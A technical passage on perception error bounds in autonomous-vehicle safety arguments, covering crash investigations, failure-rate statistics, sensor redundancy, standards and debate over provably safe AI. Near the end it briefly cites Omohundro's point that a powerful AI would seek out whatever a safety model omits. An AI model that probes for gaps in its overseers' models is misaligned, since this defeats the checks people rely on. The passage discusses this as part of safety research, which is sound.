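In the Simplex architecture, a general design for systems with a backup controller, the recovery region is the set of states from which the backup can always keep the vehicle safe. The backup must take over before the vehicle leaves this region. But Simplex determines the vehicle's state from the same perception module as the main controller, so an estimation error can delay the switch until after the vehicle has left the region.

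The proof must also cover the interval between the moment the bound fails and the moment the fallback begins. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². If the alarm is immediate, the car needs 40 m to stop. If the alarm takes one second, the car needs 60 m. If the wrong estimate also makes the controller accelerate at 3 m/s² during that second, the car needs 74.4 m. Each distance must also include the error in the last reliable distance estimate. At 10 m/s, with the same one-second delay and no acceleration, the car needs only 20 m before adding that error, so slowing down in doubtful conditions can restore a proof that no longer holds at full speed.

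A delay that is acceptable for one vehicle may be too long for another. WAAS allows 6.2 seconds because an aircraft on approach has height to spare and can climb away. A car at 70 mph covers 194 m in that time, about twice its stopping distance. Computation also adds delay. Checking a lane certificate took Chow and colleagues 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 70 mph travels 5.6 m.

The fallback may also need perception. To stop in its lane on a bend, a car must locate the lane, which is a problem if the lane detector triggered the alarm. The car can follow the last reliable path for a short time, but the uncertainty in its position grows as it does so. The proof has to include that growth, as the widening tubes of van Wijk and colleagues do.

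False alarms limit which fallback is acceptable. Sudden braking on a clear motorway can cause a collision, and a human driver who has had nothing to do for an hour is a poor backup. A monitor that flags three-quarters of error-free frames cannot be used to trigger emergency stops. It could at most slow the car, and with that many alarms the car would drive slowly nearly all the time.

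## Judging a guarantee that rests on a perception bound

Without redoing the mathematics, a reviewer can find most of the gaps in a safety argument for a camera-guided vehicle by asking which errors the bound covers, under what conditions it holds, what evidence supports it, how rare violations must be, and what the vehicle does after one. Published papers often do not answer these questions.

### What published guarantees leave out

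Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on controlling, verifying and monitoring machines. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags. Assumptions about models, such as the form of the equations of motion, accounted for 53.8% of the tags, and those about sensing and perception for 8.5%. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share under safety guarantees than under guarantees of feasibility (that a workable plan exists) or performance.

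These figures cover only what researchers write down. Some papers include perception in a general statement about the model, and Li and colleagues may have tagged those statements as abstraction. They also expect that their search under-represents work on perception and that page limits explain some omissions. Deployed vehicles may therefore have sensing requirements that no paper mentions. But readers of a published safety theorem often cannot tell what it requires of the sensors.

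Li and colleagues advise researchers to state those requirements, for example as limits on sensor noise, missing measurements and delay, and as minimum detection rates for safety-relevant objects. They also ask for a short sensitivity analysis showing how the guarantee weakens as perception gets worse. For the vehicle that approaches a wall under the rule v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 3), this analysis could be a single sentence stating that an overestimate of 1 m lets the vehicle come within 2 m of the wall, an overestimate of 2 m lets it come within 1 m, and an overestimate of 3 m lets it touch the wall.

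For guarantees that involve chance, they recommend stating two probabilities separately:

Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs (guarantee holds) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the acceptable share of failed runs, and δ is the risk that an unlucky choice of calibration data made the bound too small. An ordinary conformal bound combines the two in a single average failure rate. The earlier 95% bound from 99 calibration errors applies to images instead of runs, and for it α would be 8% with δ at 10%.

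### Which errors the bound covers

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and what path it had predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
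|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

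The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. The software discarded the past positions whenever the classification changed, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but none of the predictions put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

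A bound on position error would not have ruled this out, because the software could have located her to within a few centimetres in every frame and still made the same predictions. If a tracker treats someone walking at 1.4 m/s as stationary, its prediction for three seconds later is wrong by 4.2 m even when the present position is exact. A reviewer should look for a bound on every quantity the controller uses, including speed and predicted path, and for a limit on how long a track may lack a history.

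The car had enough time to stop. It was travelling at 45 mph and was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, which gives a stopping distance of about 42 m. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the classification changes.

### Over which conditions it holds

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a more recent failure. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving itself on a Philadelphia motorway under its driver's supervision. It hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, pushing that car into another, and two people died.

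The Ford combined radar and camera data and recorded the result five times a second. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, it reported a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the obstruction. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, it reported no vehicle, although the stationary car was about 50 m away at the start of that period. At 0.4 seconds, it reported a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, but emergency braking required a 5.

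The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond, because she was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by her phone. The case still matters to a reviewer because the car had done well in all its emergency braking tests, which were run below motorway speed. When Ford made this model, two American programmes tested braking for a stationary vehicle at up to 25 mph, and the European programme at up to 50 mph. The owner's manual gave the car's top speed as the upper limit for emergency braking, but warned that darkness could reduce performance. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems of this kind to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at motorway speed.

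A declared range of conditions offers no protection if the vehicle can leave it unnoticed. The software in Uber's test car in Tempe checked the car's location and allowed self-driving only on mapped routes, but Uber relied on the operator to observe the weather limits. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Teslas were using the company's camera-based driving software, FSD. The software itself is supposed to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions degrade the cameras' view. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact.

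Tesla's analysis suggests that a later version of the function might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not reached a final conclusion and asked Tesla for more information in a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

People can also cause perception errors deliberately, by altering objects in view or disturbing a sensor. A failure rate from ordinary traffic does not cover these attacks, because an attacker can search for a case that fails and repeat it. The safety argument should either include a bound that holds for every disturbance up to a stated size, as GUARDIAN does for changes to pixels, or explicitly exclude attacks.

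### What evidence supports it

A safety argument is only as strong as its weakest evidence. If the claim that the network's error stays within 1 m is based on 300 images, a rigorous proof about the controller does not strengthen that claim.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works on models that predict the consequences of actions, distinguishes how direct the evidence is from what level of outcome it concerns. Predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observations can carry through to decisions and persist when the model learns from the results. For a perception module, a low average error on stored images is direct evidence about those images but only indirect evidence about how a vehicle behaves in traffic.

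The reviewer can check whether the engineers fixed the bound before collecting the test images, and whether those images came from many separate drives with the final controller and a real camera.

Evidence from vehicles in service is also weak because failures can go unrecorded. Ford learned of a similar fatal crash in San Antonio nearly two weeks afterwards, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when investigators contacted the company. The NTSB points out that no federal rule requires cars to record data about partial automation. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of the crashes it is investigating. Failures that don't cause a crash are harder to notice. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back, there may be no record at all.

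### How rare a violation has to be

Suppose a perception failure has probability p in each trial. The probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If testers see no failures in n trials, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n

To show that dangerous perception failures occur less than once in ten million hours, testers need about 30 million hours without one. A thousand vehicles running day and night would take nearly three and a half years to log them. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours. If the engineers retrained the network, they would have to start again or argue that the old hours still count. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles amount to 10 million hours at an average of 20 mph, a third of what testers would need even with no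 failures.

Missing records weaken the result further. If the vehicles record only half of their failures, n hours without a recorded failure support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The confidence in that bound is only 63%. At 95% confidence, the same record shows only that the rate is below three in a million miles. They add that even this holds only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers, for example, may become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them.

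Most of the bounds in the research literature are very far from such targets. At 15 frames per second, a bound that holds on 95% of frames fails on 2,700 frames an hour. Many of those failures do no harm, so an engineer can divide the target into factors:

accident rate = rate of violations × share that are dangerous × share in which the fallback fails

If one violation in 100 is dangerous and the fallback fails in one dangerous case in 100, a target of one accident in ten million hours allows one violation every 1,000 hours. Testers can support that figure with 3,000 hours of driving without a violation, which is one ten-thousandth of the driving needed before.

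The other two factors also need evidence. By the same rule, showing that the fallback fails less than once in 100 dangerous cases takes 300 such cases without a failure. At the rates above, dangerous cases occur once in 100,000 hours, so waiting for 300 of them would again take 30 million hours. Engineers have to create them in simulation or on a test track and argue that the artificial cases resemble real ones. Each factor must also apply to the situations left by the factors before it. For example, a fallback that works 99 times in 100 overall may work far less often in the fog that caused the violation.

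### Redundancy and shared causes

Using independent sensors could similarly reduce the testing needed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail with probability 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/n². They give object detection with lidar, cameras and radar as an example. To meet a target of one failure in ten million hours, two independent sensors could each fail in one hour out of about 3,200, and testers could support that rate with about 9,500 hours per sensor.

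The saving depends almost entirely on the sensors failing independently. If 1% of one sensor's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as dense fog, the two fail together about once in 316,000 hours, roughly 30 times the target rate. Training two networks on the same data can have a similar effect, because the data may include too few people in wheelchairs or overturned lorries. Testers could measure the rate of joint failures directly, but showing that it is below one in ten million hours would take the 30 million hours of testing that redundancy was supposed to save.

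A reviewer should also ask how the software combines the sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, a car that brakes when either one detects an obstacle fails to brake for 0.01% of them. A car that brakes only when both detect it fails to brake for almost 2%, more than with one sensor, though it has far fewer false alarms. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar alone, and the system may not have treated a radar signal as enough to brake. Radar also picks up bridges and other fixed structures, so manufacturers may design cars to delay or withhold braking for a stationary object that only the radar detects. A second sensor used this way mainly reduces false alarms and does little to prevent missed cars.

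Tesla began removing radar from its perception system in mid-2021 and has since relied on cameras alone. Glare can blind the cameras, and the function meant to detect the glare presumably works from the same images. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the software did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver in time, and each time it had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Because both failures had the same cause, multiplying their separate probabilities would have given far too low an estimate of the chance that they happen together.

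### What the vehicle does after a violation

No bound of this kind holds all the time, so the safety argument also has to cover what happens when the bound fails. In the Tempe collision, the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, concerned about false alarms, had designed it to withhold braking for the next second, and it did not alert the operator during that time. After that second, the strongest permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. In such cases the software only slowed the car gently and sounded an alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact.

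The remaining protection was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. Uber had previously cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely checked whether operators followed its procedures, although it had the recordings to do so. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and changed the software to brake hard even when that can only reduce the force of the impact.

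The Ford in Philadelphia did monitor its driver, using a camera and software that estimated where she was looking. For the last five seconds before impact, the software recorded with high confidence that she was attentive and had her eyes on the road. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The fallback for one perception system depended on another, which measured the direction of her gaze correctly but could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at the phone. If a safety argument relies on the driver taking over, a reviewer should ask for the error rate of the driver-monitoring system and how long the driver needs to take over.

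### What standards and regulators ask

The main international standard on this subject for road vehicles is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, test the vehicle in them, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they have not yet discovered. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for machine learning. Developers derive requirements for the learned component from the vehicle's safety requirements, justify their choice of training and test data, and assemble the evidence into an argument. Neither document sets a maximum estimation error or requires a particular proof method, so developers have to choose and defend their own figures.

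American regulation specifies what the vehicle must achieve. Under a rule that applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029, emergency braking must prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph the brakes must activate, but they need not reduce the speed by any set amount. The requirements also apply at night. A manufacturer can meet them without stating any perception bound. The track test covers the camera, software and brakes together, which is an advantage. But it consists of a small number of runs in prepared scenes, so passing it supports only a weak statistical claim about other roads.

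The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still working on its rules for AI. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it proposed partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace reports that reinforcement learning and generative AI will follow later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities still lists the specifications as a proposed amendment, together with a proposed third issue of its guidance on machine learning (EASA, 2026).

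The second issue of that guidance, a concept paper from EASA, comes closer to addressing error bounds than the road standards do. EASA expects applicants to define the operating conditions of the learned component as well as those of the aircraft, and to quantify how well the component performs on data outside its training set. An applicant could use a conformal bound or a perception contract to help meet these expectations, but would still have to show that the test data represent the declared operating conditions.

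### Whether guarantees can reach open environments

Researchers who study the safety of advanced AI disagree about whether such arguments can ever amount to a guarantee outside a controlled setting. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee made of three parts. A world model describes the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. For a car that steers by camera, the world model has to include how the network's estimate relates to the true scene, because the car acts on the estimate.

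Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Developers can mix levels, and the paper suggests that one might want level 5 for sensors while accepting a lower level for human behaviour.

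That may be possible for a lidar, whose range error a workshop can measure, but it is much harder for a camera followed by a neural network. The learned image generators for the taxiing aircraft and the braking car belong at level 1 on this scale. The geometric models of a single road sign come closer to level 4, but only for a perfect image of that sign.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. He takes self-driving cars as the test case because developers have spent heavily on them and lives depend on the result, yet the cars come with no formal guarantee against crashing. Their world models are rough approximations, so he thinks a proof can establish only properties of the approximation, over a short time. He also objects that a prover needs accurate data about the starting state of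 the world, and collecting that data is often the most expensive part of building a model.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss starting states in a footnote. They accept that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, and propose inferring the starting state from observations, with cautious allowances for uncertainty. In a vehicle, the perception module makes that inference many times a second, so the proposal depends on the same error bound as every other proof about a camera-guided machine.

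Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, makes a related criticism in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who tackles the safety problem by proving safety relative to a world model has, in his words, "just moved it around a bit", because they must now show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong, though he supports formal verification as one method among several.

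To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is correct, but it shows how small ε has to be. At 15 steps per second, an hour has 54,000 steps, so an ε of one in a million gives a 94.7% probability of a safe hour. A target of one failure in ten million hours requires an ε of about one in 540 billion, and testing the model to that standard again takes 30 million hours. The formula is progress because it turns the dispute about complexity into a question of measuring ε, but that measurement still has to be made.

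They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing for perception. A plan can succeed with a model that is right in ordinary situations and allows for corrections, whereas a safety guarantee depends on the rare ones. An accurate model inside a network is also of little use to a verifier if nobody can extract it.

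Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Anyone who relies on tests over a million miles of road assumes that the next million will be similar, whether or not they write this down. The survey by Li and colleagues indirectly supports this, since so many published guarantees leave their assumptions about sensing unstated. Hatfield-Dodds's alternative, a list of what could go wrong, also depends on beliefs about the world, and it is harder to check for completeness than a model that has to predict measurements.

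Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, argues that the accuracy a model needs depends on the adversary. Weak models often suffice against an ordinary human attacker, but a powerful AI would look for whatever the model leaves out. He points to engineering disciplines that build models in layers, each justified by the one below. Chip designers, for example, base their models of digital circuits on the physics of materials. A perception network has no comparable lower layer. Optics can explain how light from a pedestrian reaches the camera, but no established theory uses that explanation to predict whether the network will report a pedestrian.

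More recent work tries to make models easier to check from the start. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that a machine should learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse, and cites methods for measuring the error between the two. If engineers could measure that error in traffic as well as in training, they would have a value for ε. But the value would apply only to the conditions in which they measured it, so they would not know whether it still held in a new town or near an unusual vehicle.

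One commenter objects that Dickson attacks complete simulations of the world when some of the proposals make much narrower claims. Narrower claims are also more promising for perception. The lidar certificate of Chow and colleagues covers only large obstacles in the lane ahead, so it cannot show that a journey will be safe. But engineers can test each of its assumptions with instruments, which they cannot yet do for a claim that a camera network will recognise everything on an open road.
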